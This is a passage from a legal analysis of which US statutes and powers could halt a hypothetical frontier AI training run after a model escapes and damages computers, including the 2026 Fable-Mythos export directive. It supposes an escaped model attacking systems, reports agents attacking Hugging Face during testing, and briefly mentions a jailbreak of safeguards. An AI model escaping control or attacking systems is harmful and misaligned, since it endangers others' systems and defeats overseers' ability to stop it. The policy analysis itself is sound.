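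Section 2(a) follows the usual pattern by prohibiting new purchases, imports and installations if a foreign national has an interest in the property and the Energy Secretary finds both a link to a hostile supplier and a serious risk. Section 2(b) goes further by letting the Secretary control the continued use of equipment that American companies installed before the order, including by requiring them to disconnect or remove it. The Secretary must first make the findings about the supplier and the risk, but section 2(b) does not repeat the foreign-interest requirement.

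It is unresolved whether IEEPA lets the government order an American utility to remove equipment that the utility owns outright, according to an analysis published by the National Law Review (2026). The government might rely on a continuing foreign link, such as a maintenance contract or a supplier's remote access to the software. If judges accepted section 2(b) without such a link, a machine's foreign origin could be enough to bring it under IEEPA, and most AI chips would qualify. A halt order based on the chips would still require a declared foreign threat that stopping the run would address.

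Judges may not rule on the question soon. The Energy Department has until 24 December to publish its rules, and Mondaq (2026) says the order has no immediate effect. Trump signed a similar order in May 2020, and the department took seven months to issue its main prohibition, which covered some Chinese equipment serving critical defence sites. The Biden administration revoked that prohibition in April 2021 and later let the emergency lapse.

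The new order could give officials an indirect way to stop the imaginary run. It covers substation transformers, backup generators and uninterruptible power supplies that support critical infrastructure. If the data centre depended on Chinese-made equipment covered by the order, the Energy Secretary might try to have that equipment disconnected. He would first have to consider the effect on essential services and whether secure replacements were available, and disconnecting it would also cut off everyone else who relied on the same supply. The developer could easily object that the order's declared threat is sabotage of the grid, not a dangerous model.

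## Can export control law stop training inside the United States?

Export controls govern what may leave the country, but they can also affect work in an American data centre. The Fable-Mythos directive of June 2026 led Anthropic to switch off two models within hours, for Americans as well as foreigners. Export rules also give officials some influence over the hypothetical training run, but much less, because the run can continue without its foreign engineers.

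### Exports that happen at home

In the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA), Congress told the President to control exports of civilian goods, software and technology that also have military uses. The previous export statute had lapsed in 2001, and presidents had since kept the controls running under an IEEPA emergency. ECRA gave the controls a permanent legal basis, so they no longer depend on an emergency.

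The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) carries out the Act through the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). A company needs a licence only for certain items, destinations, buyers or uses, and most civilian exports need none. The EAR cover shipments out of the United States, shipments between foreign countries and transfers within a foreign country, but generally not sales between American companies within the United States.

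The deemed-export rule is the main exception. If a company releases controlled technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States, the EAR treat the release as an export to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. U.S. citizens, green-card holders and people with asylum do not count as foreign persons. The rule covers releases to a Canadian engineer on a work visa, for example, but not to a Canadian engineer with a green card.

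BIS usually changes the controls by publishing a rule, which can take months. It can act much faster by sending an is-informed letter, a private notice telling one company that it needs a licence for particular exports. The letter takes effect at once. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) explains that Commerce has sent such letters fairly regularly to stop exports of chips and chip-making equipment to China, often as a first step towards a public rule. In August 2022, for instance, the government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell its best AI chips to China, and BIS published general controls that October.

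### The letter of 12 June

In April 2026 Anthropic shared its Mythos model with a limited group of companies and institutions. It considered the model's ability to find security flaws in software too risky to spread more widely, according to Fortune (2026). On 9 June it launched Mythos 5 and a public version, Fable 5, built to refuse some questions about cybersecurity and biology.

Three days later, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic an is-informed letter. It required Anthropic to get a licence before giving either model to any foreign person, "wherever located", and threatened criminal and civil penalties. Lutnick did not explain why the restriction was necessary, according to News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), which reprints Bloomberg's report. HEAL Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic’s Claude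 Mythos 5* (2026) reports that the requirement would last until BIS sent another letter changing or cancelling it.

The ban covered Anthropic's foreign employees as well as its foreign customers. The company could not sort its users by nationality at short notice, so it switched off both models for everyone that night and left its other models running. The UK's AI Security Institute, which had been testing the two models, also lost access.

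Talks began almost immediately, and Anthropic's technical staff met Commerce Department officials on 15 June. On 26 June Lutnick lifted the licence requirement on Mythos 5 for a list of trusted organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign staff. The list included more than 100 American institutions, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026). Fable 5 remained unavailable. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported that Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time".

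He ended the requirement for both models on 30 June, according to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026), and Anthropic began restoring access the next day. The controls had lasted 18 days.

### Two accounts of the danger

The government's public case came mostly from David Sacks, the former White House AI czar. He said that a "highly credible trusted partner" of both Anthropic and the government had demonstrated a jailbreak, a way around Fable 5's safeguards. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) cites reports that the partner was Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power. According to Sacks, the jailbreak could make a cyber weapon work, and officials turned to export controls as a last resort after Anthropic refused their request to fix the fault or withdraw the model. Administration officials also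 said that the company had not responded seriously to the warning.

In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic said that the government had offered only verbal evidence of a narrow technique, which amounted to asking the model to read some code and fix the flaws. It said that the flaws the model found were few, minor and already known, and that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find them. It also said that the government, the UK institute and others had spent thousands of hours testing the safeguards before the launch without finding a jailbreak that worked broadly. Anthropic argued that no developer could promise perfect safeguards, and that applying this standard to everyone would essentially halt new releases.

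Neither account is easy to check. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter supporting Anthropic's view that officials had overstated the threat. But if Amazon raised the alarm, it had little commercial reason to exaggerate a fault in a company it partly owns. Defense Secretary Hegseth publicly celebrated the controls as proof that the Pentagon had been right to break with Anthropic, which strengthened suspicions that the government was punishing the company. Lifting the controls did not settle the dispute, because neither side explained exactly how Anthropic had dealt with the concern.

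### The two provisions that Lutnick cited

Lutnick relied on section 744.22(b) of the EAR and section 4817(b)(1) of ECRA. Section 744.22(b) lets the Bureau of Industry and Security require a licence for any item subject to the EAR if there is an unacceptable risk that it will reach a "military-intelligence" user or use. That rule applies to a short list of countries, including China, Russia, Venezuela and Iran, but Lutnick's letter covered every foreign person.

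The government could argue that a country-by-country ban would not have worked, because someone in a friendly country might pass the model's abilities on to Chinese intelligence. Semafor reported that officials were worried about a Mythos partner with close links to China, reportedly a South Korean telecommunications company. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities gave officials a factual basis for finding a risk. But the law firm found no precedent for using that risk to justify a licence requirement for every foreign person, whatever their country or purpose. The argument is also weaker for restricting access to the model than for restricting exports of its weights, because Anthropic can monitor users and cut them off but can't recall copied weights.

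Section 4817 concerns emerging and foundational technologies that are essential to national security. It lets Commerce impose interim controls, including by telling one person that a licence is now required, so an is-informed letter is a natural way to use it. However, Commerce is supposed to identify the technology first, through a process that involves other departments and public notice. In a letter published by the Office of Rep. Liccardo (2026), two Democrats and two Republicans in the House asked Lutnick whether he had done this and, if not, on what basis he could skip it. They also asked for the evidence of a military-intelligence risk.

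For a halt order, this procedural dispute matters as much as the one over jailbreaks. A half-trained model might well be an emerging technology, but officials could not complete an interagency review with public comment overnight. Unless they had identified the technology in advance, they would have to rely on the military-intelligence rule. That rule might not cover an accident inside an American company, which does not obviously involve a foreign spy agency.

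### Is using a model the same as receiving it?

A customer who uses Fable 5 sends a question over the internet and gets an answer back, while the weights stay on the servers. If that exchange does not release the model's technology, the deemed-export rule gave Commerce no power over foreign users inside the United States.

BIS's guidance supports that view. Harvard Law Review cites a 2016 rule in which BIS said that being able to access technology is not in itself a release, because it does not reveal the technology. In advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS also told cloud companies that letting customers use software remotely was not an export if the customers received no technology or source code. Mayer Brown notes that these opinions were still on the BIS website when Lutnick wrote to Anthropic.

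Commerce could argue that distillation, in which someone trains a model on another model's answers to a huge number of questions, counts as a release under the deemed-export rule. Anthropic has complained that Chinese laboratories do this. Harvard Law Review counters that the rule excludes object code, the form of a program that a computer runs, even though a skilled person can work backwards from it to something like the source code. If that laborious copying doesn't count as a release, it is hard to see why distillation should.

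The EAR define technology as information necessary to develop or use a controlled item. Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, suggests that a model's answer might therefore be controlled technology itself if it helped someone build a hacking tool. That would avoid the problem of release, because the user plainly receives the answer. But Lutnick's letter restricted the models, not particular answers, and did not identify which controlled items the answers would help make. The argument would support a ban on certain outputs better than a ban on all foreign use.

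Congress has considered giving Commerce the missing power. In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to foreigners' remote use of controlled American technology, but the bill had not become law by mid-November. BIS had pressed for it, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). A judge might take that request as a sign that BIS doubted its own authority, but it would not be conclusive, because agencies sometimes ask Congress to confirm a power they believe they already have.

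### Why weights are an easier target

Rozenshtein considers weights the clearest fit for export controls because they are the technology itself. Anyone who copies the file has the model, so Commerce would not need a theory of how distillation or the model's answers transfer technology. A letter about the weights would apply to the hypothetical training run because engineers handle the weights of a half-trained model, whereas a letter about customer access would not apply because the model has no users yet.

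The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule, published in January 2025, added the weights of the most powerful unpublished models to the list of controlled items under a new entry, 4E091. In May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. BIS formally removed 4E091 on 19 November 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

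No general rule now singles out model weights, but BIS can still send an is-informed letter about them, because section 744.22(b) covers any item subject to the EAR, whether or not it is on the Commerce Control List. Mayer Brown suggests that BIS could instead use 0Y521, a holding category that lets BIS control a new item before working out a permanent entry. A 0Y521 control would apply to every developer at once, whereas an is-informed letter usually goes to one company.

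A developer could still argue that the deemed-export rule doesn't cover weights, because the rule excludes object code and weights are much like it, being numbers that a machine runs and no person can read. The government could answer that weights are technology. The Diffusion Rule would have supported that answer, since it listed weights in the technology group, but the government has rescinded the rule and would have to make the case without it. The developer's argument would not protect a developer that sent weights abroad, because sending any kind of software abroad can count as an export.

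The EAR also exempt technology and software that the owner has published. Harvard Law Review calls this a plausible defence for Anthropic, because so many people had access to Fable 5. The defence seems weak, since people could use the model but not download it. The imaginary developer has published nothing, so the exemption would not help it. The exemption could help a company that planned to release its weights publicly, because published weights would normally be outside the EAR. Officials who wanted to prevent publication might need another law.

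### Legion LegalTech's lawsuit

Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer, challenged the letter in court, though Anthropic itself never did. The San Jose company uses Anthropic's models in its drafting and case-management software for lawyers. Some of its developers are Canadians working in Canada, so the ban would have cut them off even if Anthropic had been able to tell which users it covered.

Legion sued the government on 23 June in the federal court in Washington, D.C. It claimed that the directive exceeded the government's powers under ECRA and IEEPA, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026). Legion also argued that the models and their answers were informational materials, which IEEPA exempts. The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026) reports that Legion asked the judge to set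 the directive aside and said it would seek a preliminary injunction. Legion argued that the case was urgent because nobody could win back "competitive ground lost during a suspension".

Commerce lifted the controls a week later, and Legion dropped the case once access returned, according to *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026) from Spencer Fane, the law firm that represented Legion. No judge ruled on whether remote use is a release, or whether Lutnick could apply the military-intelligence rule worldwide. Legion might have struggled to get a ruling, because Congress has exempted most export decisions from ordinary judicial review.

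Anthropic did not challenge the directive in court, though it was willing to sue the administration and was already fighting the Pentagon's decision to label it a supply-chain risk. Instead, it called the directive a misunderstanding and negotiated, which got both models back in 18 days. A developer that received a letter about its training run would have a similar choice, and its lawyers would know that Commerce could lift the letter before a court reached the hard legal questions.

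### A letter about the imaginary run

The June letter stopped Anthropic from providing two finished models to foreigners but did not restrict training. Under its terms, Anthropic could have kept training new models throughout the 18 days, and its American employees could have kept working on Mythos 5 and Fable 5.

The Commerce Department could send the hypothetical developer a letter covering the half-trained model's weights, every checkpoint and any close successor. The letter would immediately stop the developer from sending a checkpoint to a foreign subsidiary or an overseas cloud, which would fill the gap that the Berman Amendment may leave in an IEEPA order. However, the developer could still continue training the model in the United States.

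The developer would have to cut off engineers who are neither citizens nor green-card holders. Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026), in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations of the U.S. AI Industry?*, report that up to 70 percent of technical staff at leading laboratories are foreign-born, and conclude that a ban on foreign nationals would exclude most of these companies' engineers. That overstates the effect, because many foreign-born engineers are citizens or have green cards. The share that the law counts as foreign persons must be smaller, perhaps much smaller at a company that sponsors its staff for residency.

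Sorting employees is also much easier than sorting customers. An employer must check each new employee's right to work and, when applying for certain skilled-worker visas, certify whether it needs an export licence to share its technology with the worker. A well-organised developer could remove the foreign engineers' access to the weights in a few hours. A badly organised one might pause the training run to find out who could open which files, but would then restart it.

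After that, the company could continue training with only American citizens and permanent residents. Training is largely automated, and engineers mainly watch for errors and deal with failed chips. A large developer probably has enough US persons to do this, though they would work longer shifts on a model that had already escaped once. A small team that depended on two or three foreign specialists might have to stop.

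A broader letter that also covered the training code and the technical knowledge behind it would disrupt training more, because foreign engineers could not debug the program or discuss the model's design with colleagues. The run might slow down, and the next model would take longer to build. But the letter would also keep those engineers from helping to find out why the model escaped. Rozenshtein made this objection to the June directive, and Lutnick's exemption for Anthropic's own foreign staff two weeks later removed the problem for Mythos 5.

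Commerce could not easily use the deemed-export rule to make the cloud provider switch off the machines instead. The provider's foreign technicians may be able to access the servers, but BIS does not count potential access as a release. If one of them actually opened the weights, the simplest remedy would be to take that person off the job.

Commerce could issue the letter quickly, and few companies would risk criminal penalties as heavy as IEEPA's over a legal theory. The letter could not order a halt to training. Its main effect on training might be as a bargaining tool, since a developer that wanted its foreign staff back might agree to pause.

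### Controls on Americans' work

If a ban on foreigners leaves an American team at work, officials would probably turn to section 744.6 of the EAR, which restricts what US persons may do even when they export nothing. In October 2022 BIS used it to require a licence before Americans could support advanced chip production in China. Within days ASML, the Dutch maker of chip-manufacturing machines, told its American employees to stop serving customers in China.

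That episode shows how quickly the power can stop skilled people from working, but ECRA limits the power to certain kinds of work. The Bureau of Industry and Security lists Americans' activities connected to nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, missiles, some chemical plants, foreign maritime nuclear projects and foreign military-intelligence services. In December 2022 Congress extended the last category to foreign military, security and intelligence services generally, and in July 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security (2024) proposed rules to use the wider power.

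Training a commercial model for an American company is not among the activities Congress listed. Officials might have a better argument if tests showed that the model could help someone make a biological weapon, since they could say that the engineers were supporting weapons work. Even then, they would be treating the training of a general-purpose model as help for a weapons programme that might not exist. The model in the imaginary case damaged computer systems, which is even further from anything on the list. If a foreign army had commissioned the model, section 744.6 would be a strong basis for an order to the American staff.

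### Controls on chips

Export rules for chips are much more developed than those for models, but they mostly apply after the chips leave the country. A provider that rents a cluster in the United States to an American developer exports nothing, and the EAR's rules on in-country transfers apply to transfers within foreign countries.

The newest chip rule comes closer to controlling training. *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), took effect on 19 November and targets overseas data centres that rent computing to companies headquartered in China, other arms-embargoed countries or Macau. Exporters need a licence if they know that a data centre will provide such companies with more than 12 million units of total processing performance, BIS's measure of a chip's computing power. That is about 760 Nvidia H100 chips at 15,824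 units each, far fewer than a frontier training run uses. BIS states that it wants to make it harder for these companies to train advanced models.

The rule also applies to chips already exported. If an overseas data centre starts renting too much computing to a covered company, BIS treats the change of use as a new transfer, and the operator needs a licence even if it had no part in the original shipment. WilmerHale questions whether ECRA gives BIS all of this authority, because the agency had previously advised that renting out computing power was not subject to the EAR. If courts accept BIS's position, the agency could write a similar rule requiring an overseas data centre to get a licence before taking over a halted training run.

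For now, the rule would not stop an American developer from renting a foreign cluster, because its data centre restrictions depend on where the customer is headquartered. The rule also lets BIS send letters requiring licences for specified items, people or destinations, so BIS could try to block further chip shipments to that cluster, though it could do little about chips already there.

BIS removed the Diffusion Rule and, as Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) notes, also deleted the companion rule that extended American controls to certain weights produced abroad. A letter about the existing checkpoints could keep the developer from moving this run overseas. But if the developer started over there with new weights, Commerce would have to rely on controls over the code, the engineers' knowledge or further chip shipments.

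## Which other US laws might be used to stop a training run?

Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer and vice chair of the federal Super Intelligence Task Force, called existing laws more than sufficient for AI laboratories, according to Infobae's *El Pentágono dará a conocer qué leyes rigen a los laboratorios* (2026). He relied on his own reading of those laws and on the view of Andrew Ferguson, chair of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC). The Straits Times' *US Pentagon chief tech officer says government will detail laws* reports that on 4 November he promised the task force would publish the laws that apply to these companies "in the next week or two". The task force does not appear to have done so by early December.

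Besides the DPA, IEEPA and the export rules, officials could try lawsuits, secrecy laws, the powers of the states, and emergency powers over communications and electricity. Most of these would do little to stop the hypothetical run, and the more promising ones generally require a judge's approval.

### Closing communication lines

Section 706 of the Communications Act of 1934 lets the President close radio stations and wire facilities. Gigafact's *Does president have broad powers over communications networks during wars and emergencies* notes that some people read it as a "kill switch" for the internet. In 2020 Senator Rand Paul and a bipartisan group of colleagues introduced a bill to amend the section, but Congress did not pass it.

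Under the official text in govinfo's *Title 47—Telecommunications § 606*, the President can close a radio station after proclaiming any national emergency, but can close a "facility or station for wire communication" only after proclaiming a war or a threat of war. An emergency alone is not enough for wires, although JURIST's *No Congressional Approval Needed* (2025) describes the section's powers as available in wartime or a national emergency. Data centres connect to the world mainly through fibre-optic cables, so officials would need to meet the stricter condition for wires. An accident at an American company would not meet it unless a foreign government had caused the accident or threatened to retaliate for the damage.

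Even in wartime, closing the data centre's outside lines would not necessarily stop the run, because the network linking the chips is inside the building and the developer usually stores the training data there too. Officials might argue that this internal network is itself a wire facility, but to accept this, a judge would have to treat a computer much like a telephone exchange. The power would work better against a run spread across several sites, because officials could close the cables between them.

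A closure could last until six months after the war or threat ended. The section provides for payment when the government uses or controls a facility, but not when it only closes one. A company that wilfully disobeyed would face a fine of only $5,000, though individuals could go to prison for a year.

### Cutting the power

Section 202(c) of the Federal Power Act gives the Energy Secretary emergency authority over electricity in a war or a power shortage, or when he finds an emergency from "other causes". He can act without notice or a hearing, so he could issue an order within hours. The section lets him require connections and the "generation, delivery, interchange, or transmission" of electricity, but it does not expressly authorize him to disconnect a customer.

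The Energy Department has mostly used section 202(c) to keep electricity flowing. During a winter storm in January 2026, it let grid operators call on backup generators at data centres, which freed power for other customers without requiring the data centres to stop computing. In a real shortage, the Secretary might direct electricity to hospitals and leave a data centre without enough. But a dangerous model does not create a shortage, so using section 202(c) against the imaginary run would require a broader reading of both when the Secretary can act and what he can order.

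Section 215A of the same Act, which Congress added in 2015, is worded more broadly. If the President declares a grid security emergency because of an electronic attack on the grid, or the imminent danger of one, the Secretary can order any measures he considers necessary to protect it. Each order lasts up to 15 days, and he can renew it. If the escaped model were attacking power companies, he might order a utility to disconnect the data centre. The developer would reply that the attacking copy was already running elsewhere, so stopping the training would not protect the grid. It could also argue that software acting on its own had not committed the "malicious act" that the section requires.

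### Cybersecurity directives

The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) can issue emergency directives quickly. In December 2020, after hackers had tampered with network software made by SolarWinds, it told federal agencies to disconnect or power down the affected products immediately. These directives bind civilian agencies and cover systems that contractors run for them, but they do not bind a private developer training its own model.

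President Trump's June 2026 order on AI security, Executive Order 14409, did not change this. National Law Review's *Balancing Innovation and Risk* reports that the order told CISA to issue more directives across the federal government, and that it must not be read as authorising compulsory licensing or approval of AI models. Other agencies can give security orders to some private companies. The Transportation Security Administration did so with pipeline operators after the 2021 ransomware attack on Colonial Pipeline, but its authority covers transport, not data centres.

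### A Justice Department lawsuit

The Justice Department could ask a federal judge to stop the run, even without a statute written for the purpose. The main precedent is *In re Debs* (1895). In 1894, Eugene Debs's American Railway Union refused to handle trains carrying Pullman sleeping cars, disrupting rail traffic across much of the country. The government obtained an injunction, Debs disobeyed it, and the judge jailed him for contempt. The Supreme Court unanimously upheld his punishment, holding that the government could ask a court to remove obstructions to interstate commerce and the mail.

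Government lawyers would argue that a model breaking into companies' computers obstructs commerce too. However, the government sued the strikers while they were still blocking the railways, and a training run does not itself block anything. Judges have also become warier of suits that Congress has not authorised. In the Pentagon Papers case of 1971, Justice Thurgood Marshall objected that the government was asking the Court to forbid conduct that Congress had declined to prohibit. In 1980 a federal appeals court refused to let the Justice Department sue Philadelphia over police brutality without a statute authorising the suit.

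A lawsuit would still have practical advantages. A judge can issue a temporary restraining order within a day, sometimes before hearing from the other side. The order normally lasts up to 14 days, and the judge can extend it once for the same period. It also binds anyone who knows about it and helps the developer evade it, so a cloud provider could not keep the run going without legal risk. A developer that disobeyed would face contempt, with fines the judge could raise every day.

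Officials would find it hard to persuade the judge that only a halt would be enough. The developer would claim to have fixed the fault, and the judge might let training continue but forbid tests on any machine connected to the internet. Officials would need evidence that the model was dangerous even without those tests, and few of them would know much about the model on the first night.

### Computer-crime law

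The government has used court orders to stop dangerous software many times. In 2011 a federal judge let officials take over the servers controlling Coreflood, a network of hijacked computers (a botnet), and send the infected machines a command that stopped the malware. In 2021 the FBI used a warrant to delete hackers' backdoors from hundreds of American computers running Microsoft's email software. Investigators could use similar orders to find and disable escaped copies of the model on other companies' machines. A magistrate can approve a warrant by telephone at any hour.

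Seizing the training cluster under a warrant would be harder. Agents may seize property used in a crime, but they need probable cause to believe a crime occurred. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act generally requires a person to have intentionally sent damaging code or intentionally accessed a computer without permission, and an engineer whose test went wrong probably did neither. Prosecutors would have a better case if the developer learned what had happened and ran the same test again. Agents also usually copy data instead of removing the machines, which would preserve a checkpoint as evidence but let training continue.

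The damaged companies could sue for an injunction under the same Act. But the Act bars claims for negligent design of software, which would probably rule out a suit over the hypothetical accident.

The Justice Department announced a Super Intelligence Task Force on 5 November 2026 to coordinate criminal enforcement and the lawsuits it brings over AI, according to National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ's New Super Intelligence Task Force*. On 3 December the department issued guidance on how prosecutors will judge AI companies' efforts to obey the law. EconoTimes' *Justice Department Sets Corporate Compliance Guidance for Super Intelligence* (2026) reports that one official recommended limiting what AI agents may do, monitoring them in real time and welcoming independent tests.

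Neither step creates a new offence. According to Slaughter and May's *Frontier AI And Federal Cybersecurity Oversight* (2026), Executive Order 14409 had already directed the Attorney General to prioritise prosecuting anyone who uses AI to break into or damage computers. A developer that lost control of its model is a different kind of defendant.

### The Federal Trade Commission

The FTC can act against businesses without proving a crime. Section 13(b) of the FTC Act lets it ask a federal court for an injunction if it has reason to believe that a company is breaking consumer protection law or is about to. The FTC must then start its own case within 20 days or the injunction lapses.

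The FTC would probably try to stop the imaginary run by calling the developer's security an unfair practice. It would have to show that the practice was likely to cause consumers substantial injury that they could not reasonably avoid, and that the benefits did not outweigh the injury. In 2015, a federal appeals court accepted that the FTC could bring such a case against Wyndham, a hotel company, over poor data security. The FTC would have an easier case against the developer if the model had exposed customers' personal data than if it had only disabled company servers. The FTC could also allege deception if the developer had promised the public that its tests were safe.

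In 2021 the FTC reached a settlement requiring Everalbum, which ran a photo app, to delete face-recognition models built from users' pictures. But Everalbum agreed to this, and the complaint was about how it had obtained consent to use the photos. In a contested case over safety, a judge might order better security and allow training to continue.

FTC investigations usually take months. Cato Institute's *We're Setting Guardrails on AI, but What About the Government?* cites reports that the agency is already investigating OpenAI over a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, during testing. That investigation could help the FTC prepare for the next accident, but the agency would still need evidence about the company involved.

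### Secrecy laws

The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 lets the government order that an invention be kept secret if publishing a patent on it might harm national security. Thousands of these orders are in force. But officials can use the Act only after someone has applied for a patent, and developers do not need to patent a half-trained model. An order would also forbid only disclosing the invention, so the developer could continue the run in secret.

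The Atomic Energy Act is stricter. It treats information about the design of nuclear weapons as "restricted data" even if a private person worked it out without government help. In 1979 the Justice Department used the Act to stop *The Progressive* magazine from publishing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. The government dropped the case that September after similar information appeared elsewhere.

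If tests showed that a model could explain how to build a nuclear weapon, officials might argue that its weights contained restricted data and that uncleared engineers could not handle them. This argument might interrupt training, but it would fail for the hypothetical model, which attacked ordinary computers.

Secrecy law is better suited to preventing theft than to stopping a training run. Feldman, Xiao and Dagher (2026) argue in *Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies* that Washington must treat the security of leading AI companies as a national security responsibility rather than a private business decision. A president who accepted that argument could secure the model weights without stopping the run.

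### What the states could do

State frontier AI laws mostly require companies to disclose information. California's Legislative Analyst's Office (2026) says that state's requirements focus largely on public reporting. Developers must report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, according to the statute's text on CounselStack. The Attorney General can seek civil penalties for violations.

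The imaginary escape might not have to be reported. As enacted in 2025, California's law counts a loss of control as a critical incident if it causes death or bodily injury. Property damage alone generally has to exceed $1 billion to count, although a model's deception of its developer to get around controls can also qualify. New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027, and Illinois will require annual independent audits from 2028, according to Tam, in *United States*. Neither the New York law nor the Illinois law gives officials the power to halt training.

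A governor's general emergency powers might do more. California's Emergency Services Act lists cyberterrorism among the conditions that can justify a state of emergency, and the governor can use all of the state's police power in the affected area during one. Governor Gavin Newsom used the Act in March 2020 to order Californians to stay at home, which closed many businesses. He could try to use it against a data centre in California within hours, although an accident is not an obvious case of cyberterrorism. He would have much less control over a cluster in Texas, even if the developer were based in San Francisco.

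Newsom has sought a clearer power. In September 2026 he ordered state agencies to draft new safety rules that included the "kill switch" he had vetoed in 2024, according to *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies* (Kuang, 2026). In November, *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) recommended that the state gain authority to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models* (UA.News) reports that the recommendations are not binding and would need the legislature's approval. *California Governor Seeks Action on AI Safety Bills Within 30 Days* (Saxena) reports that by late November Newsom's administration had drafted the legislation, and that he wanted lawmakers to pass it within 30 days, before he left office.

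Until then, a state attorney general might do better in court. State law generally lets the attorney general sue to stop a public nuisance, meaning conduct that unreasonably interferes with the health, safety or property of many people. This is a firmer basis for a lawsuit than *Debs*, and a state judge can issue a temporary order within a day. The state would still have to show that continued training, and not only careless testing, threatened the public.

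The table ranks these options by how much of the imaginary run they could reach, and then by speed.

| Rank | Power | Reach | Speed | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Justice Department injunction suit | Developer and provider, nationwide | A day or more | No clear statute behind the suit |
| 2 | State nuisance suit | Mainly companies based or operating in the state | A day or more | Proof that training itself is the danger |
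| 3 | Governor's emergency order | Data centres in the state | Hours | No precedent for AI |
| 4 | Computer-crime warrant | Escaped copies; perhaps the cluster | Hours | An accident may not be a crime |
| 5 | FTC injunction | Developer | Days at best, usually months | Proof of harm to consumers |
| 6 | Section 215A, grid emergency | Data centre's power supply | Hours | Needs an attack on the grid |
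| 7 | Section 706, wire closures | Outside connections | Hours | Needs war or a threat of war |
| 8 | Section 202(c), electricity | Power supply, indirectly | Hours | No express power to disconnect |
| 9 | Atomic Energy Act | Models containing nuclear weapons data | Days | Wrong kind of danger |
| 10 | Invention Secrecy Act | Inventions in patent applications | Weeks or more | Does not forbid use |
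| 11 | CISA directive | Federal systems only | Hours | Does not bind the developer |
| 12 | State frontier AI laws | Reports, audits and penalties | Days to years | No halt power |

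## Would the President need clear permission from Congress?

None of the federal laws that officials might use to order a halt mentions AI training, so government lawyers would have to rely on general words such as "allocate". The developer would reply that a president needs clearer permission from Congress to do something so drastic. The Supreme Court has accepted similar arguments several times since 2021, including against emergency measures.

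### The steel seizure of 1952

In the winter of 1951–52, the steelworkers' union and the steel companies could not agree on a new contract. Federal mediators failed to settle the dispute, and the union called a nationwide strike for 9 April. American troops were fighting in Korea, and almost every weapon they used contained steel. A few hours before the strike, President Truman ordered his Commerce Secretary, Charles Sawyer, to take over most of the country's steel mills and keep them running. Sawyer told the companies' presidents to go on managing the mills for the government. They obeyed under protest and sued.

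Truman's lawyers argued that the President has "inherent power" to prevent a national catastrophe, as chief executive and commander in chief. They did not rely on a statute. Within two months the Supreme Court ruled against him by six votes to three, and the workers then struck for 53 days. Justice Hugo Black wrote that the power had to come from an act of Congress or from the Constitution, and he found it in neither.

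Truman had chosen not to use three laws. The Selective Service Act of 1948 let the government seize a plant that refused to fill a compulsory government order. The DPA then still had requisition powers, which let the government take property under certain conditions, but Truman's lawyers called this route "much too cumbersome, involved, and time-consuming", according to the opinions on FindLaw. The Taft-Hartley Act of 1947 would have let him seek a court order postponing the strike for 80 days. Congress had passed that act over his veto, according to Teaching American History's *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*, and many people saw it as hostile to unions. The union had already delayed its strike for 99 days.

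Congress had considered giving presidents the power that Truman claimed. In 1947 the House voted down, by more than three to one, an amendment that would have let the President seize an industry to protect public health and security. Justice Felix Frankfurter, who voted against Truman, found that Congress had authorised seizures at least 16 times since 1916, always with limits. He concluded that Congress had deliberately withheld the power in 1947.

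A halt order would differ from Truman's steel seizure because the government would not take possession of anything. That difference would not save an order issued without a statute, since Justice Black's objection was that Truman had made a policy that only Congress could make. Officials might still be tempted to act without a statute, as Truman did, because the Commerce Department's rules under the Defense Production Act (DPA) require a written plan and a shortage before it can allocate anything. A president who skipped the DPA to save a few hours would give up the best legal argument for the order.

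Frankfurter left open whether a short seizure that ended automatically unless Congress approved it would have been lawful. A president with no suitable statute could try the same approach by halting the run for, say, ten days and asking Congress to extend the order. But no other justice raised the possibility, and Frankfurter did not endorse it.

### Jackson's three categories

In *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Company v. Sawyer*, Justice Robert Jackson agreed with the result but thought that the extent of a president's power depends on whether Congress supports or opposes the action. Judges now rely more on his separate opinion than on the majority opinion.

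The President's legal position is strongest when Congress has authorised his action, expressly or by implication. Judges then read his powers generously, and the challenger has to persuade them that the action is unlawful. Congress has probably authorised a DPA order sending the developer's chips to defence work, and an IEEPA order ending a foreign company's lease. Citing a statute is not enough, though. If a judge decided that the DPA's power to "allocate" does not include a plain ban on training, an order imposing one would lack that authorisation.

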